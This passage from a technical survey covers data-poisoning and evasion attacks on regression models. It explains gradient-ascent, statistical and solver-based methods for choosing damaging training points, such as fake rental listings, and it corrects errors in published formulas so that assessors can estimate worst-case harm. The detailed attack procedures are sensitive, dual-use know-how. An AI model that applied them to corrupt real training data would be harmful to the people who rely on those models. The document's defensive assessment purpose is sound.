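Other studies make the learner the leader. The learner publishes or deploys a trained model, and an adversary then changes the data the model is applied to. This is evasion, not poisoning, but both literatures use the terms "Stackelberg game" and "bilevel", so their results are easy to confuse.

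*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) uses email spam as its main case. An email provider commits to a filter, and the senders then redesign their messages, incurring some penalty for the changes. The provider chooses the filter that performs best after the senders have responded. If the senders have several equally good responses, the provider plans for the one that harms it most. The game is not zero-sum here either, but for a different reason than in poisoning. A fraudster wants profit, which is not the exact opposite of the provider's goal of catching spam without losing honest mail.

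Brückner and Scheffer argue against making the adversary the leader, because an adversary who moved first would reveal how the data were going to change, and the learner would only have to fit a model to the changed data. This objection holds for evasion but not for poisoning. A poisoner's points are mixed with clean ones and unmarked, so the learner receives them but cannot tell which they are.

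The game can also be set up so that neither player sees the other's move. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) identifies conditions under which such a game has a single Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own. Brückner and Scheffer warn that a learner can rely on a Nash equilibrium only if it is unique, the adversary is rational and the adversary knows nothing about the model. The last condition fails once a spammer can send test messages and see which ones get through.

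For linear regression, the adversary's response has a simple form. Tong, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners*, consider an adversary who wants the prediction for a case to be close to some target z and pays a cost c times the squared change in the features. Against one learner with weights w and no intercept, their solution reduces to

x′ = x + w (z − w·x)/(c + ‖w‖²).

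The change moves the prediction a fraction ‖w‖²/(c + ‖w‖²) of the remaining distance towards the target. With c = 0.1, that fraction is 47% for a slope of 0.3 and 36% for the ridge slope of 0.238. Smaller weights always reduce the adversary's influence in this game, whereas the ridge penalty made the (1, 0) poisoning attack worse.

Tong and colleagues extend the game to several learners who commit to their models at the same time and face one adversary. The adversary prepares a single attack for all of them, as a spammer does with a template. Each learner's best model depends on what the others choose. The exact game is hard to solve, so Tong and colleagues replace each learner's loss with an upper bound. The resulting game has exactly one symmetric equilibrium, which convex optimisation can find. In their experiments, the equilibrium models withstood attacks much better than linear regression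 with standard penalties.

*Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho, 2025) gives an example closer to everyday regression. A surveyor values houses with a linear model, and an owner whose house is 4 km from the station claims a shorter distance to get a higher valuation. Such an adversary usually has many equally good lies, because the model uses only the weighted sum of the features, so a false floor area can raise the valuation as much as a false distance. The paper therefore uses the pessimistic version of the game, in which the owner picks whichever of these lies is worst for the surveyor. It also requires the false record to resemble the true one, since nobody would believe an owner who claimed that a distant house was next to the station.

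Learner-first games are NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. *Optimal learning from verified training data* identifies a class of least-squares problems for which global solutions can still be found. These methods assume that the adversary leaves the training data alone, so a good result does not imply that the same procedure would withstand poisoning.

### What an assessor has to write down

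Before calculating a worst case, the assessor has to specify the attacker's side of the bilevel problem as carefully as the learner's. Two assessments of the same regression can differ by a large factor because they assume different attackers.

The assessor should state the budget as both p and n, so that nobody confuses α with the poisoning rate. If the learner keeps old data and adds new records every month, the attacker's points also accumulate, so the budget should cover the whole period for which the learner keeps them.

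The allowed values need limits in the original units, such as rents between 500 and 2,500 a month. The learner cannot safely take these limits from the highest and lowest values in the data it receives, because an attacker could stretch the range by submitting an extreme record. Separate limits for each feature may also permit impossible combinations, such as a flat of 15 square metres with five bedrooms. The similarity rule of Benfield and colleagues restricts whole records, but it uses cosine similarity, which depends only on the proportions between features. An attacker could therefore multiply every feature by the same factor without breaking the rule.

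Whether the attacker can choose responses may matter more than any other assumption. If the response in the ten-point example must be 0.3, the honest value at x = 1, the attacker does best by claiming a feature of about 0.47. The clean MSE is then only 0.00013, about sixty times lower than with a free response. Fixing the response at 1 instead would not reduce the damage at all. An assessor who holds responses fixed therefore has to report the values used and explain why the attacker could not change them.

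The attacker's knowledge determines which data and which procedure go into the lower level. A black-box attacker solves the problem with substitute data, so an assessor who assumes one must refit the real model with the resulting points to find the actual damage. That damage cannot exceed the true white-box maximum under the same budget and limits. The attacker may also be wrong about the procedure. An attacker who expects least squares and sends (1, 1) to the ridge learner causes an error of 0.0018 when 0.00405 was possible. The learner should not count on this difference unless it can keep the procedure secret.

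The game must also specify the learner's whole procedure, including how it chooses λ. If the learner tries several values of λ on the data it receives and keeps the one with the lowest error, the attacker's points influence that choice too. A calculation with a fixed λ would omit this part of the learner's response.

A full statement of the game for a rent model trained on 1,000 listings from a public website might read as follows. The attacker can add up to 50 listings, so α is at most 5% and the poisoning rate at most 4.8%. Each added listing must have one existing neighbourhood, a floor area between 15 and 150 square metres and a rent between 500 and 2,500 a month. The attacker chooses both the features and the rents, has copied all the public listings, and knows that the learner uses ridge regression with a fixed λ of 0.1. The damage is the increase in MSE on 300 tenancies that the learner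 has verified independently and never used for training.

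## Searching for damaging points by gradient ascent

Trying every possible attack is infeasible when there are many features and many poisoning points, so assessors usually estimate the worst attack by gradient ascent. They start from a rough set of poisoning points, calculate which small changes would raise the clean MSE fastest, make those changes, refit the model, and repeat until the error stops rising.

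Jagielski and colleagues brought this method from classifiers to regression in 2018, and later papers have used their attack as a benchmark. According to *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Biggio and colleagues used gradients in 2012 to poison support vector machines, a family of classifiers. In 2015, Xiao and colleagues did the same to PDF malware detectors that relied on LASSO, ridge regression or the elastic net, which combines the LASSO and ridge penalties. Jagielski and colleagues adapted the 2015 attack to regression as a baseline and then looked for ways to improve it.

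### How the fit changes as a point moves

With implicit differentiation, an assessor can calculate from one fit how a small change to each value in the poisoning points would affect the clean MSE. Changing each value separately and refitting the model would take more than 27,000 refits per step for 100 poisoning points with 275 features.

Let x include the constant feature again, so that w includes the intercept. After every fit, the learner's weights satisfy

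Σ xⱼ(yⱼ − w·xⱼ) = (n + p)λJw,

where the sum runs over all n + p training points and J, as before, exempts the intercept from the penalty. The learner refits after each move, so this equation holds both before and after the move, and its two sides must change by the same amount. That requirement determines how w changes.

Take one poisoning point with features x_c, response y_c and current residual s = y_c − w·x_c. Let G be the matrix A + Σ xⱼxⱼᵀ + (n + p)λJ from the learner's explicit response, with the sum over the poisoning points. If the attacker changes the response, the weights change at a rate given by

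G ∂w/∂y_c = x_c.

If the attacker changes the point's k-th feature, x_ck, the rate is given by

G ∂w/∂x_ck = s e_k − w_k x_c,

where e_k has a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. The two terms on the right are separate effects of the same move. A larger feature value lets the point's residual pull harder on weight k, but it also changes the model's prediction at that point by w_k, and so changes the residual.

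The attacker's score W is the MSE on m clean points. Its gradient with respect to the weights is

g = (2/m) Σ xᵢ(w·xᵢ − yᵢ),

and the chain rule combines this with the rates above. There is no need to solve a separate system for every feature of every point. Because G is symmetric, it is enough to solve G v = g once, and then

∂W/∂y_c = v·x_c,

∂W/∂x_ck = s v_k − w_k(v·x_c).

The same v works for all p points until the next refit.

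In the ten-point example, suppose the attacker starts with a poisoning point at (0.5, 0.85). The slope is then 0.385, the residual is 0.657, and G is 3.85 + 0.25 = 4.10.

Since the clean MSE is 0.385(w − 0.3)², g is 0.066 and v is 0.016. The score therefore rises at a rate of 0.0080 with the response and 0.0074 with the feature, so the point moves up and to the right until it reaches (1, 1).

Two formulas in the 2018 paper contain errors, so anyone who writes this code should check the gradient against a numerical difference. The general formula transposes the product of w and x_c, which changes the direction of the step when there is more than one feature. *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the correct version. A simplified formula for least squares uses the clean model's prediction where it should use the point's response. At (0.5, 0.85),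 it gives a negative derivative for the feature and would move the point inwards, away from the best attack.

LASSO's penalty has a kink at zero, so moving a poisoning point slightly normally leaves the zero weights at zero. The linear system should therefore include only the features with non-zero weights, and the penalty drops out of G. Jagielski and colleagues also drop the penalty, but their formula keeps every feature. In least squares, the columns for a categorical feature such as neighbourhood add up to the constant feature, so G has no inverse unless the assessor leaves out one column for each categorical feature.

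Solving the system takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters, which Müller and colleagues regard as prohibitive for deep neural networks. For a linear regression with a few hundred weights, it takes a fraction of a second.

### The search loop

The search by Jagielski and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Copy p clean training records at random, change their responses and fit the model to all the data.
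2. Take one poisoning point, calculate its gradient and move it a step in that direction.
3. Set any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.
4. Refit the model and go on to the next point.
5. After moving all p points, compare the score with its value before the pass. Stop if it has changed by less than 0.00001, and otherwise start another pass.

They tried seven initial step sizes between 0.01 and 1 and kept the one that did the most damage at a poisoning rate of 20%. Whenever a step made no progress, they shortened it by a quarter. To save time, they moved a different point on each processor core, so the update to one point did not account for simultaneous changes to the others. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues go further in their 2026 attack by moving a whole batch of points together before retraining the model.

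Step 3 works well for numerical features but not for categorical ones, because it can place a point half in one neighbourhood and half in another. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues note that earlier attacks treated categorical features as numbers and rounded them afterwards. Rounding changes the points the search chose, so an assessor should measure the damage after rounding.

### Three choices that change the result

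The loop leaves open what responses the points start with, which values the attacker moves and which clean data supply the score.

The search can stall if a poisoning point starts with a harmless response. A point exactly on the clean least-squares line doesn't change the fit, so the clean training error is at its minimum, g is zero, and the point doesn't move. Jagielski and colleagues therefore start by replacing each copied response y with 1 − y, or with 1 − y rounded to 0 or 1. The first option leaves a response of 0.5 unchanged, whereas rounding starts every response at an end of the range, where the most damaging response always lies for fixed features in least squares. They also tried many ways of choosing the starting features, but found no significant improvement over picking records at random.

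In the ten-point example, the attacker does more damage by moving the response as well as the feature. Starting from (0.5, 0.85), a search that moves only the feature ends at (1, 0.85), where the clean MSE is 0.0050. If the search also moves the response, it ends at (1, 1), where the clean MSE is 0.0080. Rounding the initial response to 1 and then moving only the feature leads to the same point.

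The attacker can compute the score on the clean training points or on a separate validation set. Xiao and colleagues used the training points so that the attacker wouldn't have to collect more data, and they added the learner's penalty on large weights to the score. Jagielski and colleagues tested both datasets.

Their baseline starts from 1 − y, moves only the features and scores on the training data. They compared it with other combinations on three datasets: house sale prices, doses of Warfarin and interest rates on loans. They took 1,400 records from each, used a third for training, a third for validation and a third for testing, and averaged the results over five runs. For LASSO on the house prices, the MSEs were:

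| Starting response | Values moved | Scored on | 12% poisoning | 16% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − y (baseline) | Features | Training | 0.034 | 0.047 | 0.054 |
| Rounded | Features | Training | 0.080 | 0.145 | 0.172 |
| 1 − y | Features and response | Training | 0.040 | 0.047 | 0.052 |
| Rounded | Features and response | Training | 0.080 | 0.145 | 0.172 |
| 1 − y | Features and response | Validation | 0.369 | 0.369 | 0.369 |

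Rounding the starting responses more than triples the error at 20%, from 0.054 to 0.172. Scoring on validation data raises it to 0.369, or 6.83 times the baseline, the largest gain in the paper. The paper's text attributes this gain to the rounded start, but its results table and list of the best attacks both give the unrounded start, 1 − y.

Moving the responses makes almost no difference when the search maximises the error on training data. This is unsurprising from the rounded start, where the responses are already at the ends of the range. From the 1 − y start, it suggests that the search is failing, because the attacker could push the responses to the ends and do at least as well as from the rounded start, yet the error is 0.052 instead of 0.172. The table gives the error on test data, which needn't agree exactly with the error on training data, but that mismatch can't easily explain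 a threefold gap.

Validation data probably help so much here because the house-price model has 275 features and only about 470 clean training points. With so many features, a model can fit the training points closely and still predict badly elsewhere. For example, if a neighbourhood has only one flat in the training data, the attacker can distort that neighbourhood's weight without raising the training error much. A score computed on other flats will reflect more of this damage.

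The error of 0.369 is also above 0.25, so the poisoned model is worse than a constant prediction of 0.5. It is just as bad at 12% poisoning as at 20%. Either 12% is enough to do nearly all the damage possible, or the extra points are poorly chosen. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

The choices mattered less for the loan data. With LASSO at 20% poisoning, the baseline attack produced an error of 0.027 and the best attack 0.0376, which is 39% higher. Jagielski and colleagues observe that a linear model fits the loan data poorly, so the error is high even before an attack, and they suggest that poisoning points have less room to differ from the honest ones.

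No combination was best in every case. Across ridge regression and LASSO on the three datasets, the rounded start was the better choice in five of the six cases, moving the responses in five, and validation scoring in three. An assessor should therefore run all eight combinations and keep the most damaging result.

This search is practical to run. On the house price data, the best attack took about 337 seconds for ridge regression and 408 for LASSO, using four 32-core machines. On the loan data, the LASSO attack took 160 seconds. At 337 seconds per run, trying eight combinations with ten random starts each would take about seven and a half hours.

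### A statistical attack without a search

Jagielski and colleagues also designed a much faster attack, *StatP*, which uses no gradients. The attacker estimates the mean and covariance of the training data and draws points from a normal distribution with those parameters. It then rounds every feature to 0 or 1, gets the model's prediction at each point, and sets the response to whichever end of its range is further from that prediction.

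An attacker can use *StatP* without knowing the training records, the type of regression or the fitted weights, but must be able to query the model. It therefore suits a deployed service that retrains on new data better than an unreleased model. It generated its poisoning points in about 0.1 seconds on the house price dataset and 0.01 seconds on the loan dataset.

*StatP* chooses responses well, for the same reason that the rounded start does, but it doesn't take into account how strongly the features it chooses move the fit. In the ten-point example, the features have a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of about 0.29, so roughly 57% of the drawn points round to x = 1 and 43% to x = 0. Points at x = 0 have no effect on a line through the origin, so the attacker wastes almost half the budget. With many features, *StatP* tends to choose corners close to the bulk of the data, while leverage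 is higher at corners far from it. Rounding each column separately can also put a flat in two neighbourhoods or in none.

The attack's points may also be easy to spot. Müller and colleagues report that, after rounding, the points form a few isolated clusters in which every value is extreme. Jagielski and colleagues describe the points as similar in distribution to the training data, but that is true only before rounding.

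*StatP* was usually weaker than the best gradient attack. But it did about as well for ridge regression on the health and loan data, and 11% better for LASSO on the loan data. For ridge regression on the PDF malware data from the 2015 study, it beat the gradient attacks by 40%. These exceptions matter to an assessor because the gradient search could have chosen the same points as *StatP*, so where *StatP* did better, the search had missed a stronger attack.

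In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) argue that, under particular conditions, an attacker can poison linear classifiers without the computationally demanding bilevel search. For regression, it is therefore worth running an attack that needs little compute alongside the search, and using the points it produces as an additional starting point for the search.

### Scoring on clean and poisoned data together

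Wen and colleagues kept the gradient loop but changed the attacker's objective. Their attack, *Nopt*, maximises

E = |L(all data)/L(clean data) − (n + p)/n|,

where L is the learner's summed loss. If the poisoning points resemble the clean ones, the total loss grows in proportion to the number of points and E is near zero. The attacker tries to make the training data as scattered as possible around the fitted line, which Wen and colleagues say may erode the learner's confidence in the model as well as worsen its predictions.

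The clean loss in the denominator is fixed before the attack, so maximising E means maximising the total training loss, which is the zero-sum objective. In the ten-point example, with a little noise added so that the ratio is defined, this objective still favours the harmless point (0, 1). *Nopt* may well find harmful points in practice, since points far from the line often move it, but its objective does not require the points to move the line.

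Wen and colleagues report that *Nopt* produced a higher MSE than the 2018 attack in all 16 combinations of four datasets and four types of regression. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the increases ranged from 8% to about fourfold. However, they attribute the advantage to the model's error on the scattered training set, so these figures are poor evidence of damage to predictions on clean data. They also present the same numbers twice, once as results for different regression types at 20% and once as results for LASSO at 4%, 12% and 20%, so at least one set of labels must be wrong.

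The comparison may also use a weak version of the 2018 attack. For LASSO on house prices at 20% poisoning, Wen and colleagues report an MSE of 0.085 for that attack and 0.10 for *Nopt*, whereas Jagielski and colleagues had reported 0.369 for the 2018 attack. The experiments may differ in other ways, but an assessor has no good reason to replace the clean-data objective with E.

### How the search goes wrong

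Gradient ascent stops at a local optimum, a set of poisoning points that no small change can make more damaging, even if a very different set would do much more damage. In the ten-point example, a poisoning point that starts just below the clean line moves down and ends at (1, 0), where the clean MSE is 0.0015. The MSE would be 0.0080 at (1, 1), but to get there the point would first have to cross the line, where it does no damage.

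When the attacker uses several points, the position of each affects where the gradient moves the others, which can make the attack more or less damaging. If one point is at (1, 1) and another at (1, 0), the slope is 0.368. This fit is already too steep, so the gradient moves the low point up to the high one, and the clean MSE rises to 0.0220. If both points start below the line, both end at (1, 0) and the clean MSE is only 0.0041.

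Random restarts are the simplest remedy. Holistic AI's open-source library includes a gradient attack on regression, but by default it uses one start and at most 15 iterations. An assessor should raise both numbers and keep the highest result over the restarts. An average over runs, as in the 2018 experiments, is suitable for comparing methods but not for estimating a worst case. The library also builds its attack around ordinary least squares, so the points may be poorly chosen if the learner uses another method.

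The search can also stop before it reaches any optimum. At (0.5, 0.85), a plain gradient step of size 0.05 raises the clean MSE by about 0.000006. This is below the stopping threshold of 0.00001, so a search that took only such steps would end after one pass and miss most of the achievable damage. Longer steps or a lower threshold would prevent this.

A search guided by a validation score selects points that harm the validation records, and the damage on new records may be smaller. The assessor therefore needs a third clean set for the final measurement, as in the three-way split that Jagielski and colleagues used.

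Most searches also hold the penalty λ fixed. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* describes a 2021 attack on logistic regression in which the learner re-chose λ as the data changed. The chosen λ rose with the number of poisoning points and pushed the weights towards zero. If the learner will tune λ on the poisoned data, the assessor should at least retune it before measuring the damage, and preferably include the tuning in the search.

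All these failures lead to an underestimate of the harm an attacker can do. If a gradient attack raises the clean MSE to 0.05, an attacker can do at least that much harm under the stated limits, but a low MSE after the attack doesn't prove that the regression is safe.

Later work replaced the hand-written loop with general optimisation solvers. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues report that the solver approach of *Design of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression Using Bilevel Optimization* produced stronger attacks than gradient descent in almost all cases. Their own method handles categories without rounding. But both methods find only local optima in realistic cases, and theirs still starts from responses of 1 − y rounded to 0 or 1.

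## Solving the attacker's problem with optimisation solvers

Optimisation solvers are general-purpose programs that look for the best values of unknowns under given constraints. An assessor can use one to choose the poisoning points and the learner's weights together, whereas gradient ascent refits the model after each move. Solvers have found somewhat stronger attacks this way. Some can also prove an upper limit on the damage, but for ridge regression they have proved an attack optimal only in very small cases.

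### From two levels to one

The ridge loss is convex, so a set of weights minimises it exactly when the gradient is zero. The assessor can therefore replace the learner's minimisation with its zero-gradient equations. The bilevel problem becomes

maximise over P and w: (1/n) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)², summed over the clean points,

subject to Σ xⱼ(yⱼ − w·xⱼ) = (n + p)λJw, summed over all n + p training points,

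with every value in P between 0 and 1. As before, x includes the constant feature and J exempts the intercept from the penalty. The solver now treats w as one of its own unknowns, but the equations leave it no real choice, because only one w satisfies them for any given P. Optimisation papers call this the KKT reformulation, after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions that hold at an optimum. Here those conditions are just the zero-gradient equations, because the learner's weights have no constraints.

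In the ten-point example the unknowns are x, y and w, and the single equation is

w(3.85 + x²) = 1.155 + xy.

The equation contains two products of unknowns, xy and wx². With more features, each poisoning point contributes terms that multiply two of its feature values by a weight. A solver can simplify such a term by defining a new unknown. For example, setting u = wx turns wx² into ux, but a product of two unknowns always remains.

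These products make the problem nonconvex. In a convex problem, the midpoint between two permitted solutions is also permitted. With y fixed at 1 in the example, x = 0 with w = 0.3 and x = 1 with w = 0.444 both satisfy the equation. Their midpoint, x = 0.5 with w = 0.372, does not, because a learner who receives the point (0.5, 1) fits a slope of 0.404. The attacker's objective adds a second difficulty. The clean MSE rises as the slope moves away from the clean slope of 0.3 in either direction, so it can have one peak above that slope and another below it.

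Local solvers, such as KNITRO and Ipopt, stop at a solution that no small change can improve. Global solvers, such as Gurobi and SCIP, try to prove that no better solution exists anywhere. They replace each product of variables with a few linear inequalities, giving a relaxed problem that is easier to solve but less exact. For example, if w and x both lie between 0 and 1, the inequalities allow the product at w = x = 0.5 to be anything from 0 to 0.5, although the true value is 0.25. The relaxed problem allows every solution that the original does, so its maximum is an upper limit on the damage.

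The solver then splits the ranges of the unknowns and repeats the calculation on each part, discarding any part whose upper limit is below the value of the best attack found so far. The largest error in a relaxed product is the widths of its two ranges multiplied together and divided by four, so halving both ranges cuts the error to a quarter. The search ends when the highest upper limit among the remaining parts equals the value of the best attack. With thousands of products, there can be far too many parts to examine.

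### All the points at once, or a batch at a time

*Design of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression Using Bilevel Optimization* uses a commercial solver in two ways. One strategy optimises all the poisoning points at once. The other optimises a batch, adds it to the training data, treats it as fixed, and moves on to the next batch. On two realistic datasets, both strategies did better than a benchmark attack.

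Batches make each problem much smaller. For 60 poisoning points with 35 numerical features each, the solver has to choose 2,100 feature values at once, but only 210 if it handles six points at a time. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues say they also used batches to reduce the risk of the solver getting stuck in a poor local solution.

The drawback is that the solver chooses early batches without accounting for later ones. Suppose the attacker in the ten-point example adds two points, one per batch, both with a response of 1. The best first point is (1, 1), and the best second point is then (0.93, 1), which gives a clean MSE of 0.02214. If the solver could revise the first point, it would move it to (0.93, 1) as well, raising the clean MSE to 0.02224.

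Guedes-Ayala and colleagues add this kind of revision by putting all the poisoning points into the training data from the start, with provisional values. The solver optimises one batch while holding the others fixed, keeps the new values only if they increase the clean MSE, and moves on to the next batch. Each batch is therefore optimised with all the other points present, including their categorical features, which the earlier method ignored until it reached them.

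### Categories as yes-or-no choices

Guedes-Ayala and colleagues represent each entry in a categorical feature's group of columns as an unknown that can only be 0 or 1, and require each group to add up to 1, so a poisoning point cannot belong partly to one neighbourhood and partly to another. The earlier solver method left categories fixed because treating them as continuous numbers and rounding them afterwards had brought no improvement.

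Yes-or-no unknowns have one advantage for a solver. If b is 0 or 1 and the weight w lies between −M and M, four linear inequalities capture the product z = bw exactly:

−Mb ≤ z ≤ Mb and w − M(1 − b) ≤ z ≤ w + M(1 − b).

The first pair makes z zero when b is 0, and the second makes z equal to w when b is 1. Terms that multiply a weight by two category entries therefore become linear. Terms that include a numerical feature still contain a product of two continuous unknowns.

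The same technique would work for the responses, which Guedes-Ayala and colleagues hold fixed. With the features fixed, the ridge weights are a linear function of the responses, and the clean MSE is convex in the weights. At least one worst-case attack therefore sets every response to 0 or 1, and the solver could choose between these two values for each response.

In practice, the full problem with yes-or-no choices was too hard for solvers, so the paper uses a simpler procedure for the categories:

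1. Optimise the numerical features in batches, with the categories fixed.
2. Take one poisoning point and build two alternatives, one with the highest-weighted category in every group and one with the lowest.
3. Pick the alternative whose prediction is further from the point's response. Keep it if it increases the clean MSE, and refit the ridge regression.
4. After doing this for every poisoning point, optimise the numerical features again.

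For a fake listing with a very high rent, this usually means choosing the cheapest neighbourhood and the cheapest value of every other category, to put the rent as far as possible above the prediction. The procedure compares only two of the many possible combinations and ranks them by residual, ignoring leverage. A rare neighbourhood with a middling weight might do more damage. In the experiments, further rounds of flipping after the first brought no improvement.

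### Errors in the bound on the weights

The inequalities for categories need a limit M on the learner's weights, and so does any global solver. If M is too large, the relaxation is loose and the solver is slow. If M is too small, the solver excludes attacks that push a weight past M, and any proof of optimality is wrong.

Guedes-Ayala and colleagues derive a limit from the clean data, but their derivation has a gap. They use the singular values of the feature table, which measure how widely the data spread in different directions. In a direction with singular value σ, ridge regression multiplies the responses by σ/(σ² + λ). The proof takes the factor's value at the smallest σ in the clean data as its maximum, because added points can only increase the smallest σ.

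However, the factor rises with σ until σ reaches √λ, and only then falls. With λ = 1, the factor is 0.10 at σ = 0.1 and 0.50 at σ = 1, so an attacker who widens the data in a narrow direction can raise the factor fivefold. Categorical data make the problem worse. The columns for each categorical feature, such as neighbourhood, add up to 1 in every record. With two such features, the difference between their sums is always zero, so the smallest σ is zero and the formula would force every weight to be zero.

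The theorem also refers to the largest singular value, but its proof uses the smallest. In addition, the proof uses λ where it needs (n + p)λ, because the paper's loss is an average.

A valid limit follows from the same reasoning. With the correct scaling, the factor never exceeds 1/(2√((n + p)λ)), its value at the peak. Responses between 0 and 1, after subtracting their mean, form a vector of length at most √(n + p)/2. Multiplying the two gives

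|wᵢ| ≤ 1/(4√λ)

for every weight except the intercept, whatever the attacker adds. For λ = 0.1, no weight can exceed 0.79 in size.

The paper's limits for the intercept are wrong for a different reason. They rely on the intercept being equal to the mean response, which is true only if every feature averages zero across all the training points, including the poisoned ones. The features here run from 0 to 1, so the intercept is the mean response minus w·x̄, where x̄ holds the feature averages. If the learner in the ten-point example fits an intercept by least squares and receives the point (1, 1), the intercept is −0.10, which is outside the paper's limits of 0.15 and 0.24.

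The printed zero-gradient equations also need correcting. They contain λw where the derivative of the penalty is 2λw, so they describe a learner with half the stated penalty. These mistakes are most serious for claims about the worst possible attack, but the assessor can still measure the damage from any attack the solver finds by refitting the model on the poisoned data.

### How much stronger the attacks were

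The experiments used the house-price and Warfarin datasets from the 2018 study, with 300 training, 250 validation and 500 test points. The house data had 35 numerical and 19 categorical features, and the Warfarin data had 3 numerical and 38 categorical features. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues chose λ by cross-validation on clean data and added poisoning points at what they call rates of 4% to 20%. They describe drawing that percentage of the training set, so the figures appear to be values of α. If so, 20% means 60 poisoning points and a poisoning rate of 16.7%.

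Revising the batches raised the MSE on the house data by between 1.7% and 7.8% over the earlier batch method. On the Warfarin data the gain was always below 1%, probably because the solver had only three numerical features to adjust.

Flipping categories as well gave larger gains. With all the features included, the average test MSEs over ten runs were:

| Dataset | α | Earlier method | Revision and flipping | Increase |
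|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 4% | 0.0118 | 0.0125 | 5.2% |
| House prices | 12% | 0.0191 | 0.0201 | 5.5% |
| House prices | 20% | 0.0290 | 0.0304 | 4.6% |
| Warfarin | 4% | 0.0041 | 0.0042 | 3.6% |
| Warfarin | 12% | 0.0122 | 0.0124 | 1.9% |
| Warfarin | 20% | 0.0254 | 0.0257 | 1.2% |

These increases combine the effects of revision and flipping. On the house data, the full method produced increases of 4.9% to 8.8% on training data, while revision alone produced 1.7% to 6.0% in a separate comparison with all the features. Flipping therefore seems to add about two to three percentage points. That is less than one might expect given how much neighbourhood affects house prices. A better search over categories might find larger increases.

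The strength of the regularisation penalty affected the results more than the choice of method. With λ set to 0.1 on the house data, the full method raised the test MSE by 11% to 31% over the earlier one, and the training MSE by 22% to 36%. A weaker penalty leaves the fitted weights more sensitive to where the poisoning points lie, so a careful search for those positions can increase the error more. An assessor whose model uses little regularisation therefore has more reason to run the full method.

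The percentages compare one attack with another. The tables omit the clean model's error, so the assessor can't tell from them how much harm poisoning does relative to a clean model.

### Why optimality is so hard to prove

Guedes-Ayala and colleagues also tried to solve the full problem with Gurobi. It proved optimality only for what they call a toy version, with one poisoning point and at most two numerical and two categorical features. With up to three poisoning points, Gurobi was slow to improve its solutions, and the first ones it found were no better than those from optimising the numerical features locally. On datasets of the size used in earlier studies, it did not get beyond its first relaxation. They acknowledge that their attacks may be well below the true worst case and suggest computing upper limits as future work.

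*A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* computes such limits for a related model. Logistic regression predicts the probability that a case belongs to one of two classes, and its zero-gradient equations contain an S-shaped function, the sigmoid, which is nonconvex. The paper removes this function in three steps:

1. It gives every training point a new unknown, a, to stand for the value of the sigmoid at that point. A standard result in convex analysis supplies a quantity that is never negative and is zero only when a has the right value.
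2. It requires the sum of these quantities over all the points to be at most zero. Since none can be negative, every one must be zero, so every a is correct. With the help of the zero-gradient equations, this requirement becomes a convex constraint.
3. It replaces each poisoning point's features x with the product h = ax, which makes the zero-gradient equations linear.

The substitutions also make the attacker's objective a concave function, the kind that is easy to maximise. The only remaining nonconvexity comes from products involving the poisoning points.

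Part of this carries over to ridge regression. Let eᵢ be the clean residuals and sₖ the residuals of the poisoning points after the refit. Multiplying the learner's equations by w and rearranging gives

total clean squared error = Σ eᵢyᵢ + Σ (sₖyₖ − sₖ²) − (n + p)λ wᵀJw.

With fixed responses, the right-hand side is concave in the residuals and weights. For the point (1, 1) in the ten-point example, the two sums are −0.167 and 0.247, which total 0.080 and give an MSE of 0.0080, as before. The third step is harder to transfer because a sigmoid is always positive, while a residual can have either sign, and the limits on h depend on the sign. The paper suggests extending its approach to other models but tests only logistic regression.

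In those tests, the solver SCIP was run 128 times, for up to an hour each, across eight datasets, four attack sizes and four versions of the problem. It never proved that an attack was optimal. The standard reformulation never gave a tighter upper limit than the one the paper calculates from a simple formula without optimisation. The new version gave a tighter limit for all 32 combinations of dataset and attack size, and typically reduced the gap between the upper limit and the best known attack by a factor of 1.6.

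The remaining gap between the best attack found and the upper limit ranged from 4% to 78%. On a banknote dataset with an α of 5%, the best attack raised the total clean loss to 210 and the upper limit was 249, so a perfect attack could raise the loss at most 18% higher. On a breast-cancer dataset with the same α, the gap was 62%. The smallest gap came from a stock-market dataset on which the clean model was right only 51% of the time. A model that poor has little accuracy to lose, so even a crude upper limit is close to the true maximum.

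These limits also fall slightly short of proofs, because the new version cuts off extreme values of a to avoid numerical errors, so its limits strictly apply to a slightly smaller problem. Tightening the bounds on the weights barely helped the new version, because the remaining products involve the poisoning points, whose ranges stayed almost as wide as before.

Finding damaging attacks was much easier than proving them optimal. Ipopt took less than a second on average, including the time for five random starts, on seven of the eight datasets. Its attacks cut test accuracy by up to 29 percentage points.

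### An exact answer for one point and one weight

Li and colleagues solve exactly the case where the attacker adds one point to move one chosen weight as far as possible, with the point's overall size, √(‖x‖² + y²), capped at η. An attacker might use this to make a feature look irrelevant to anyone who interprets the weights.

From the one-point formula, the chosen weight changes by

a·x (y − w₀·x)/(1 + h),

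where a is the column of A⁻¹ that corresponds to that weight. This is a ratio of two quadratic functions of the point's values. A change of variables removes the denominator and leaves a quadratic function to optimise under a single quadratic constraint. Problems of that form have exact solutions even when they are nonconvex. The relevant matrix has one positive and one negative eigenvalue, which give the largest possible increase and decrease. With B = (I + η²A⁻¹)⁻¹, the two extremes are

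(η²/2) [ −aᵀBw₀ ± √( aᵀBa (1 + w₀ᵀBw₀) ) ].

In the ten-point example, a cap of √2 just allows the point (1, 1), which raises the slope by 0.144. The formula gives a largest possible increase of 0.166 under the cap, from a point near (0.76, 1.19). The largest decrease is 0.268, from a point near (1.02, −0.98). This would leave a slope of 0.032, so the feature would appear to have almost no effect.

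Both of these points have responses outside the usual range of 0 to 1, so the formula gives only an upper limit on the worst attack within that range. For a model with d features and no intercept, the limit holds with a cap of √(d + 1), because that cap admits every point whose values lie between 0 and 1. The limit becomes looser as d grows.

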